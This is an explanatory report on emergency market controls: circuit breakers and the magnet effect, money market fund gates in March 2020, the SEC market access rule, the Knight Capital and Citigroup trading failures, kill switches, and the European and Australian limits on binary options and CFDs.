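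### The magnet effect

The pull of a halt's trigger on prices is known as the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed how it could arise. Traders who fear a halt will trade earlier than they planned, even if it is a worse moment, and these early trades can make prices swing more. The paper also considered a halt that stops both a main market and a smaller one linked to it. Traders move to the smaller market before the halt, and this displacement makes prices there more volatile.

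Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that a magnet effect doesn't require panic. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow to buy extra shares. While the market is open, the share price is roughly an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth.

Borrowing to buy shares is much riskier when the market is shut, because the borrower can't sell if bad news arrives. The optimists therefore have to sell shares to repay their debts before trading stops, and the price falls until it matches the pessimists' valuation. The optimists know this, so they start selling as the trigger approaches. Their selling makes the price more volatile and the halt more likely.

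As an invented example, suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the share trades at about $99 in an open market and has to fall by $9 when the market shuts. If the two groups are equally rich, it trades at about $95 and falls by only $5. The breaker does more damage when pessimists hold less of the wealth, which surprised Chen and his co-authors.

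The model also suggests that exchanges will tend to set triggers too tight. If they estimate how often halts will occur using prices from before the breaker existed, they will miss the extra halts that the breaker causes.

The model leaves out most of the reasons for a circuit breaker. Everyone in it sees the same news, and nobody panics or needs time to find a buyer, so a halt can't do much good. Chen and colleagues describe the model as a way to measure a breaker's costs, and say other researchers could add the benefits. Even in this model, a breaker reduces the number of days when the highest and lowest prices are very far apart.

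*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper, tested the predictions on trades from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely follow the index. It measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. As the market neared a trigger, trading became heavier, prices swung more, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. The swings also grew faster the closer the market got, according to Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

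These results fit the theory, but a market that has fallen 6% in a day has usually had alarming news, which would make prices swing even without a circuit breaker. A better test would compare similar falls under different rules. After a 6% fall, the American market was 4 percentage points from a halt under the 1998 rule, but is only 1 point away under the current rule. If traders fear the halt itself, they should sell more heavily after such a fall under the current rule.

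### The American halts of March 2020

The American circuit breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as the index nears a trigger. On 11 March, the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% and recovered without reaching the first trigger, at 7%. The index fell further after each of the four halts but never reached the second trigger, at 13%. Its largest fall was 12.18%, on 16 March.

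Three of those days are a poor test of whether traders rush to sell before a halt, because traders had little or no time to do so. Bad news had built up overnight, and the index fell 7% within six minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March, and within about a second on 16 March. The fall on 18 March is much more informative because it took more than two hours. Between 12:50 and 12:55 that day, a minute or two before the halt, traders were offering to buy and sell about as many shares at the best prices as they had in January, for most types of stock. Those offers should have shrunk if traders had been rushing to get out.

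The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body whose members run these breakers, also studied the four halts. It found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used the difference-in-differences method and found more mixed results. Prices swung more and spreads widened immediately after reopening, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, which is some evidence that the pauses brought in buyers.

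The reopening auctions worked well. Every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On most of the four days, more stocks hit their upper limits than their lower ones over the next half hour. Some prices had evidently fallen too far before the halts, although we can't tell from the rebound whether panic, thin trading or fear of a halt had pushed them down.

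The halts covered nearly the whole market, stopping trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options contracts. The main futures exchange, CME, had to stop trading by hand and took about a minute each time, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. CME now restarts futures trading five minutes before shares reopen, so that bidders in the auctions can see a recent price for the index.

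The halts may not have been necessary. Hui Chen, one of the economists who developed the model, told Vereckey that the market had shown "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as it approached the triggers and would probably have been fine without the halts.

The American halts of 2020 differed from the earlier ones in how far the market still had to fall before it closed for the day:

| Halt | First trigger | Pause | Fall that closed the market | What happened after the pause |
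|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.54% | 30 minutes | 7.2% | Closed after 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 15 minutes | 7% | Closed after 6 or 7 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 15 minutes | 7% | Closed after about 2 minutes |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 15 minutes | 20%, after a second pause at 13% | Reached neither level on any of the four days |

A pause delays news from getting into prices, so a quick fall after reopening may only bring the price to where it would have gone anyway. Such a fall therefore does not prove a magnet effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the 2016 halts delayed price discovery and also contributed to volatility and speculation.

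Evidence from single stocks is also divided. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that daily limits on share prices calm trading as prices approach them. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few Chinese stocks that rose to their upper limits while the rest of the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of those limits became six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide trigger. Buyers may also have been rushing to buy before a halt shut them out.

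### Gates on money market funds

A money market fund takes cash from investors, lends it for short periods and lets investors withdraw whenever they like. "Prime" funds lend mainly to banks and other companies. If many investors withdraw at once, the fund may have to sell loans at a loss, and the remaining investors bear that loss. In September 2008, one prime fund lost money when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. That loss led investors to rush to withdraw from other prime funds.

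In 2014, the SEC adopted a reform that allowed prime funds to restrict withdrawals in a crisis. It took effect in October 2016. The trigger was a fall in a fund's "weekly liquid assets", meaning cash and investments that it could turn into cash within a week, to below 30% of its total assets. The fund could then close a "gate", which blocked withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals. Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the reform. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that, as a gate became more likely, investors would have a strong incentive to "rush to redeem ahead of others".

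Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a fund has $100 million, including $40 million in liquid assets, and pays withdrawals out of the liquid part. After investors withdraw $15 million, it has $25 million in liquid assets out of $85 million, or 29%, and may close its gate. If w is the liquid share at the start, the fund reaches the trigger when investors have withdrawn this fraction of its assets:

(w − 0.30) / 0.70

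If a fund pays withdrawals from its liquid assets, its liquid share falls to the 30% trigger after investors withdraw about 14% of the fund when that share starts at 40%, and about 29% when it starts at 50%. Funds had to publish their liquid share every day, so investors could see the trigger approaching, and each withdrawal brought it closer for everyone else.

In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, institutional investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds, about 30% of their holdings. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the gates had made the run worse. It compared each fund's daily withdrawals with its liquid share two days earlier, the latest figure investors could have seen. In the month before the crisis, the two were unrelated. During the crisis, a fund whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower lost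 an extra 0.9% of its assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. Withdrawals were most sensitive to the liquid share in funds where that share was below 40%, which were closest to the trigger.

Investors might have left these funds because the funds were short of cash, whether or not a gate was near. Li and colleagues ran two good tests of this explanation. First, funds also publish the share of assets that they can turn into cash within one day. An investor worried about cash should care even more about this share, but it had no connection with the gates, and it had no measurable effect on withdrawals. Second, in the run of 2008, before gates existed, withdrawals were only about one-seventh as sensitive to weekly liquid assets, and the sensitivity did not increase near 30%.

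The study makes a strong case that the trigger influenced which funds investors left. It offers weaker evidence that the gates made the whole run bigger, because institutional prime funds also lost about 30% of their assets over a similar period in the 2008 run. However, *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that worries about the quality of the funds' loans set off the 2008 run but not the 2020 run. If investors had less reason to distrust the loans in 2020, the gates may help explain why they left just as quickly.

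Small investors also withdrew money from prime funds, but not more heavily from those near the trigger, probably because few of them were watching how close each fund was to it.

No fund closed its gate or charged a fee in March 2020. Only one fell below 30%, to a low of 27%, and it let withdrawals continue before shutting down later that year. T was therefore zero in the bookkeeping formula, so the gates had no benefits from being in force. The damage from anticipation still counts towards K, so an emergency power can do harm even if nobody uses it.

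The trigger also made the funds' reserves harder to use. Funds hold liquid assets to pay for withdrawals, but spending them brought a fund closer to the 30% trigger. The SEC later concluded that the rule had probably encouraged managers to sell less liquid investments instead, possibly at poor prices (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses SEC Amendments to Rules Governing Money Market Funds*, 2023). Some parent companies bought assets from their own funds to keep them above the trigger. Goldman Sachs bought $1.4 billion from one fund and $391 million from another, and Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one of its funds (Cato Institute's *Recent trouble among money market mutual funds*).

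The run stopped when the Federal Reserve made cash available. From 23 March it lent banks money to buy assets from the funds, which sold about $53 billion this way in seven business days. Over the next two weeks, the daily flow of money at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5% of their assets. Other emergency measures began around the same time, so Li and colleagues compared these funds with dollar funds outside the United States that held much the same investments but could not use the programme. The American funds recovered much faster.

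In July 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and ended the link between liquid assets and fees (SEC 2023). It also raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets, according to the SEC text quoted by Crane Data. This trigger is also public, so investors who expect heavy withdrawals tomorrow could still save money by leaving today. But investors who leave late now pay a fee, whereas a gate could have cut them off from their cash for two weeks.

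### When a known trigger causes a rush

People rush to sell or withdraw before a halt when being trapped by it would do them serious harm. American traders who fail to sell before the index falls by 7% can sell in an auction about 15 minutes later, but Chinese traders who hadn't sold before the second trigger had to wait until the next day. A company that couldn't withdraw its money from a gated fund might have been unable to pay its staff.

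Traders can also take a first halt as a warning of a worse one. This was the danger in China, where the market reopened less than 2 percentage points above the level that would close it for the day. The American market in 1997 reopened with a gap of less than 3 points, and SEC staff thought that having the two triggers so close together might have added to the selling. Today's American rule leaves 6 points between the first pause and the second, and another 7 before the market closes for the day.

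Triggers are most dangerous when people's attempts to protect themselves bring the halt closer. Selling lowers the index and withdrawals use up liquid assets, so each person who sells or withdraws gives everyone else a reason to do the same quickly. A halt that begins on a fixed date can also cause a rush, but the rush can't make it start any sooner.

One remedy is to use a trigger other than price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, finds that the magnet effect is weaker when price volatility triggers the halt. Chen recommends that regulators look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. Traders would find such a trigger harder to predict than a 7% fall, but they would also be less sure that the market would stay open on an ordinary bad day. Regulators would also have to make more decisions during a crisis, which can go wrong, as it did with the SEC's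 hurried list of banks in 2008.

Chen also recommends wider triggers in markets where prices normally swing more. South Korea may need them. On 6 November 2026, its main index fell by more than 8% within three minutes of opening and set off the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Five of the ten had come by late June (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The American market-wide breaker has stopped trading on only five days since 1988. With so many halts under one rule, researchers could compare Korean days when the index fell by 7% and recovered with days when it went on to fall by 8%. Heavy selling just before the trigger, followed by a quick rebound after the auction, would suggest that traders were reacting to the rule as well as to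 the news.

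## Stopping trading algorithms: the market access rule and kill switches

A market-wide circuit breaker trips only after a whole index has moved a long way, so it is little use against one firm's faulty software. Regulators address that problem with pre-trade checks, which block bad orders before they reach the exchange, and kill switches, which cancel orders that have already arrived.

### The ban on naked access

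Most investors send their orders to a stock exchange through a broker. The broker normally checks the price and size of each order, because it may bear the loss if a client's trade goes wrong. These checks slow orders slightly, and high-frequency trading firms compete on speed, so some brokers let these firms send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code, without the checks. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, described this as "unfiltered sponsored access", and stock traders called it naked access.

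Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, compared naked access to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license" in a speech quoted in *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), a blog post by the brokerage firm Themis Trading. All five SEC commissioners voted to end the practice on 3 November 2010, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*.

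The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out the new rule, usually called Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule. Brokers must set credit and capital limits in advance, and their systems must reject any order that would break a limit or that looks like a mistake, such as a duplicate. The rule covers brokers' own trading as well as their clients'. Each year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The SEC first required compliance by 14 July 2011, then gave brokers until 30 November for some of the requirements, including the credit and capital checks.

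Brokers and their clients had about a year's notice of the ban, so it was not abrupt. It was also narrow, since the SEC banned only one way of connecting trading software to an exchange, not the software itself. Some users still objected. Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated* reports that Adam Afshar, who ran an automated investment firm, told a conference that the rule could create a "two-tier market" in which brokers trade faster than their customers.

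### What the checks did to speed and trading costs

*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and Sokolov, 2021) compares 120 American stocks of different sizes in the weeks before and after 30 November 2011, when the credit and capital checks took effect. The data run from October 2011 to January 2012.

The number of quotes (offers to buy or sell at a stated price) fell by about 24%, and the number of trades fell by about 15%, according to the *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*. The fastest traders also became slower. The share of trades that accepted a new quote 100 to 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points.

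Trading became cheaper because the checks slowed some firms that had used their speed to profit at the expense of dealers. Suppose a dealer is offering to buy a share for $50 when bad news cuts its value to $49.95. A fast trader can sell to the dealer at $50 before the dealer lowers the offer, and the dealer loses 5 cents. Dealers recover such losses by charging everyone a wider spread. The checks gave dealers more time to change their quotes, and the amount by which prices moved against them in the 15 seconds after a trade fell by about a sixth.

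The effective spread averaged 0.067% of the share price and fell by 0.004 percentage points, or about 6%. An investor who bought $10,000 of shares and immediately sold them therefore saved about 40 cents out of roughly $6.70. Dealers' earnings per trade did not change, so competition seems to have passed the whole saving on to investors. An early draft of the study, which Themis Trading quoted, put the fall at 9.6%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

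On 30 November 2011, the day the rule took full effect, the Federal Reserve and five other central banks also made it cheaper for banks abroad to borrow dollars, and share prices jumped around the world. Calmer markets would have narrowed spreads even without the rule, so the timing is a possible weakness. The study adjusts for each stock's volatility and compares the American stocks with Canadian ones that did not trade in the United States, which were exposed to the same news but not subject to the new checks. Relative to the Canadian stocks, the American stocks had about a 16% fall in the number of trades, and a larger fall in trading costs. The study found no similar improvement around 30 November 2012, or in July 2011, when brokers had to comply with the first parts of the rule. These comparisons make it likely that the checks caused most of the change.

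The 2008 ban on short selling had the opposite effect on spreads because it drove out fast firms that competed with dealers, whereas the market access rule drove out fast firms that took advantage of them. For the market access rule, the legitimate benefit lost per day (B in the bookkeeping formula) was probably close to zero or even negative. However, the SEC adopted the rule to prevent accidents, which the study does not measure.

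### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. It had its own connections to the exchanges, so it did not need naked access. The market access rule had applied to it for a year when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure.

Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones, and a counter stopped it when the whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg.

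Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the marker on orders that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff began installing the code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

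When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders for customers who had already received their shares. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

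Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account as soon as the market opened. Assuming the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the account's $2 million limit in about one second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system was at fault.

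Knight relied on its technology team to find the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then started on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

Staff could have stopped the trading by disconnecting the system from the market, even without finding the cause, but Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so. They may have hesitated because the system also handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it would have let down many customers. Waiting was far more expensive, and Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million per minute of trading.

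Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It had reviewed its own compliance with the market access rule and concluded that it complied. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

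Brokers also had a commercial reason to weaken their checks. In October 2012 the Chicago Fed warned that some might set looser limits to send orders faster. Others relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, some of which might not catch a mistaken order before it traded.

### The duty to have a kill switch

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires algorithmic trading firms to check orders before sending them, run real-time alerts for disorderly trading, and monitor their risks after trades have gone through. A firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must also be able to block or cancel the clients' orders.

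Article 12, in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*, also requires "kill functionality". In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty program and leave the rest running.

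ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures, rather than one button wired to all its systems, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders at once.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires exchanges to have a kill switch. They must be able to cancel a firm's orders if the firm is technically unable to do so, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. This would help when the firm's own systems are part of the problem.

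### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch under Article 12 cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it does not undo completed trades. When Knight's orders finally stopped, the firm had about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It still had to close these positions, whatever the market price. Assuming the positions grew steadily, stopping after five minutes would have left Knight with a combined total of about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion.

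Cancelling open orders does not necessarily stop a program from sending more. Power Peg's orders traded so quickly that there may have been few open to cancel at any moment, so Knight mainly needed to cut the connection.

A stop can also separate two trades that were meant to go together. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Citigroup's staff at first noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares to the closing auction without a matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British banks and investment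 firms. Stopping an AI agent halfway through a series of payments could cause a similar problem by leaving the rest unpaid.

A large dealer that withdraws all its quotes at once can also hurt other traders, because investors then have fewer people to trade with just when something has gone wrong. ESMA therefore suggests gradual procedures around a kill switch to limit the disorder, though the firm must still be able to withdraw everything immediately.

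### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed the amount into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value, and the software created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through Citigroup's controls. The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates Britain's financial markets.

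| Stage | Value of the order, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Order created by mistake | 444 |
| Left after fixed limits in the order-entry system | 196 |
| Left after the first checks in the trading system | 189 |
| Left after automatic suspensions during trading | about 26 |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | 1.4 |

At 8:56 the order-entry system showed the trader 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible. Sixty-five of them were hard blocks, which traders could not override. The trader overrode all the others, then clicked "OK" on a second window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

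The order went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the rest of the day, which gave people time to notice. Even so, a broad index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup staff searched the newswires to find out why prices were falling. At 9:10 the trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order. Citigroup had sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended, and it lost $48 million.

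The controls stopped or delayed more than 99% of the mistaken order, and the final cancellation worked. But the London desk lacked the most useful check, a limit on the total value of an order, which would have blocked the whole $444 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. London's limit on each share order was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million. Citigroup had also loosened a limit in its trading algorithm when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not since checked whether the new level was effective.

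Human monitoring failed. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave and had handed monitoring to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the mistake. That desk did not act on 284 alerts. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. The risk team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

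The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. As at Knight, Citigroup's staff were slow to realise that they needed to stop, and a faster kill switch would not have fixed that.

### The 2025 review in Britain

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, against RTS 6. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reports that firms had improved their self-assessments and system validation. Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists weaknesses including out-of-date documents, patchy testing records, under-resourced surveillance and unclear ownership of trade controls. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading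 controls* (2025) says the regulator had used attestations, or formal assurances, with two firms.

Unclear ownership is especially dangerous in an emergency, because staff may wait for someone else to decide. An attestation is weak evidence that ownership is clear, since Knight's chief executive signed one less than five months before the firm's controls failed. Regulators could learn more from unannounced drills. They could have a firm introduce a harmless fault into a test system, then measure how long staff take to notice it, how long they take to decide to stop, and how long orders continue after that. If noticing and deciding take most of the time, the firm needs automatic limits more than a faster kill switch.

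## Bans on binary options and limits on leveraged retail products

People who bought binary options and contracts for difference lost money on products that worked as designed, whereas Knight and Citigroup lost their own money when their controls failed. From 2018, regulators in Europe and then Australia banned binary options and restricted contracts for difference. They used a power called product intervention, which lets a regulator stop or limit sales of a lawful product that harms retail clients (customers who are not professional investors).

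### How people lose money on them

A binary option is a bet that pays a fixed amount if the price of something meets a condition and nothing if it does not, as WealthBriefingAsia's *ESMA publishes decisions about contracts for differences and binary options* explains. For example, a client might stake $100 that the euro will be higher against the dollar in five minutes. The seller pays $180 if the client is right and keeps the stake if not. The euro is about as likely to fall as to rise, so the average payout is about $90 and the client loses about $10 per bet.

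This client has to be right 56% of the time to break even. If many clients guessed at random, about 76% would be behind after 50 bets and about 86% after 100. Real results were similar. ASIC, Australia's markets regulator, said around 80% of retail traders lose money on binary options, according to Finance Magnates' *ASIC Extends Leverage Restrictions on CFDs for Another Five Years*.

A contract for difference (CFD) pays the change in an asset's price between when a client opens the contract and when they close it. The client puts down only a deposit, called margin. ASIC's *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (2021) gives the example of a client who deposits $500 to bet on $10,000 worth of gold, a leverage ratio of 20:1. If the price of gold rises or falls by 1%, the client gains or loses $100, a fifth of the deposit.

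Australian sellers used to offer much more leverage than this, typically 500:1 on major currencies. At that ratio, a $500 deposit controls a $250,000 position, and a price move of 0.2% against the client can wipe out the deposit. Sellers also charge fees on the whole position, so a fee of 0.01% would cost the client $25, or 5% of the deposit. Sellers usually close a position automatically once losses have used up much of the deposit, so a client can lose money on a brief dip even if the price then recovers.

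In March 2018, ESMA reported that 74 to 89% of retail CFD accounts lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. ASIC (2020) reported that 63% of clients in Australia who traded currency CFDs lost money over 12 months, as did 72% of those who traded other CFDs.

### The EU's emergency power

ESMA gained its product intervention power in January 2018. To use it, ESMA must find a significant investor protection concern or a threat to markets or financial stability. It must also find that existing EU rules do not address the problem and that national regulators have not adequately addressed it. The intervention's harm to investors and market efficiency must not be disproportionate to its benefits. *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018), which renewed the CFD limits for the first time, addresses each of these conditions.

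A measure under this power expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it. ESMA announced its plans on 27 March 2018, banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from 2 July and restricted CFDs from 1 August. Sellers had three to four months' notice, so neither measure was abrupt.

ESMA (2018) set lower leverage caps for assets whose prices swing more. The last column of this table shows how far the price has to move against a client before the seller must close the position, assuming that the account holds only the minimum margin:

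| Asset | Maximum leverage | Price move that closes the position |
|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | 2.5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | 5% |
| Individual shares | 5:1 | 10% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | 25% |

The last column follows from a second rule, which requires sellers to start closing positions when an account falls to half the required margin. ESMA also barred sellers from pursuing clients for more than the money in their accounts, banned bonuses for trading, and made each seller publish the percentage of its retail accounts that lose money.

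The expiry dates gave ESMA regular chances to correct mistakes. At the first renewal it exempted some binary options that were unlikely to do much harm, including those that last at least 90 days, come with an approved prospectus and leave the seller with no stake in the outcome. It also wrote a shorter risk warning, because the original did not fit in some online advertisements.

But three months was too short to learn much about the effects. For its first review of the CFD limits, ESMA compared August 2018 with August 2017, when cryptocurrency prices were soaring. It found slightly fewer profitable accounts in 2018 and attributed this mainly to the previous year's unusual prices. EU lawmakers later extended the term to six months, with yearly renewals after the first two. The change took effect in 2022, according to Shearman & Sterling's *EU Recommendations on MiFID II Product Intervention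 Amendments*.

ESMA renewed both measures three times and let them lapse in July 2019. By then, most national regulators had permanent rules of their own or were adopting them.

### Results in Europe

The ban on binary options ended the authorised retail market in the EU, and national regulators found few breaches, according to ESMA's *Technical Advice to the Commission on the effects of product intervention measures* (2020). ESMA did not estimate how much money this saved, or how much people continued to lose to unauthorised sellers.

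For CFDs, the number of retail accounts, the volume of trading and the total money in the accounts all fell from a year earlier. Clients paid much less in costs, and fewer accounts went below zero. Most clients still lose money, though less than before, and the share of profitable accounts stayed about the same. This makes sense because a leverage cap shrinks both gains and losses.

Results were similar in Britain, which was still in the EU in 2018. ASIC's *Response to submissions on CP 348* (2022), which reviewed results abroad, reported that the share of losing accounts barely changed in the UK or the EU, while total losses and automatic closures fell. The FCA's permanent rules in Britain also covered products similar to CFDs, which made it harder for sellers to offer the same bet under another name.

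### Australia's before-and-after figures

ASIC announced almost the same CFD limits on 22 October 2020, and they took effect on 29 March 2021. It then collected figures from 63 sellers for the year before the order and the six months after. Retail clients' net losses fell 91%, from an average of 371 million Australian dollars (A$) per quarter to A$33 million.

The year before the order included the market turmoil of spring 2020, so some of this fall would have happened anyway. The quarterly figures, in millions of Australian dollars, help to show how much:

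| Quarter | Losing accounts' losses | Winning accounts' profits | Net loss | Active retail accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | 956 | 363 | 593 | 509,817 |
| July–September 2020 | 869 | 307 | 562 | 520,867 |
| October–December 2020 | 593 | 506 | 87 | 511,960 |
| January–March 2021 | 611 | 369 | 242 | 505,402 |
| *Order takes effect* | | | | |
| April–June 2021 | 177 | 156 | 21 | 357,841 |
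| July–September 2021 | 186 | 141 | 45 | 246,855 |

If we compare the six months under the order with only the six months before it, the net loss falls by 80% instead of 91%. Net losses also depend on how much the winning accounts made, which varied a lot, so the losing accounts' losses are a steadier measure. These hardly changed between the last two quarters before the order, then dropped by 71% in the first quarter under it. Markets would have had to calm very suddenly to cause that drop on their own.

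Some of the drop came from people leaving. But losses per active account were also about a third lower in the worse of the two quarters under the order than in the best quarter before it.

Most of the fall in net losses probably came from smaller bets. Retail trading volume, which counts the full value of each position, fell by 85%, from A$4 trillion per quarter to about A$0.6 trillion. If net losses had fallen by the same proportion, they would have been A$55 million per quarter, not far above the actual A$33 million.

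ASIC also used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare retail clients with wholesale clients, who have enough wealth or experience to give up retail protections and were not subject to the order. The share of accounts that lost money fell from 64% to 54% among retail clients and rose from 62% to 65% among wholesale clients, a relative improvement of 13 percentage points for retail clients. Automatic closures became much rarer for retail clients but not for wholesale clients.

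This comparison is seriously flawed because the wholesale group changed. The number of active wholesale accounts rose from 1,357 to 12,328 in a year, mostly because sellers reclassified retail clients, so after the order the comparison group consisted largely of former retail clients. Those who switched were probably keen traders, who lose more often, so the comparison may overstate the improvement. ASIC applied this method to the share of losing accounts and to automatic closures, but not to the amount of money lost, so the 91% figure is only a before-and-after comparison.

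The fall in the share of losing accounts doesn't seem to have lasted either. The share was 50% in the first quarter under the order and about 58% in the second. In the financial year 2023–24, 68% of retail clients lost money, according to ASIC's *Risky business* (2026). That is within the range of the annual figures from 2017 and fits the European finding that leverage caps make losses smaller but not much rarer.

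### Objections from sellers and clients

Sellers told ASIC that the caps would make clients deposit more money to place the same bets, which would put more of their savings at risk. In a survey by one seller, IC Markets, 43% of respondents said they had committed more margin. But 67% said they would have lost more money without the order, though they felt it had reduced their flexibility.

Other sellers in Europe and Australia argued that regulators should have punished the worst firms instead of restricting the whole product. ESMA replied that high leverage and weak protection against debts were common across the market. The Australian order was also cheap to carry out. It cost sellers about A$6.2 million in total, plus a few million a quarter for compliance. Sellers lost far more in revenue, but much of that was money their clients kept.

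The strongest claim to a legitimate use came from people who used CFDs as insurance, for example by betting against a share index while owning shares. Only four of the 32 investors who wrote to ASIC mentioned this. The order still allowed them to hedge this way, though doing so tied up more of their money.

### Professional status and offshore affiliates

The order's five-month notice period gave keen traders time to avoid it. The number of wholesale clients tripled from 2,624 in the last quarter of 2020 to 7,938 in the first quarter of 2021, before the limits applied. Sellers also redirected their bonuses to wholesale clients, which was still legal.

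The switchers were few compared with the half a million retail clients, but wholesale clients trade much larger sums. In 2023–24, the average losing wholesale client lost about A$88,000, and the average losing retail client about A$3,400. These losses totalled A$738 million for wholesale clients and A$458 million for retail clients, even though there were more than ten times as many retail clients.

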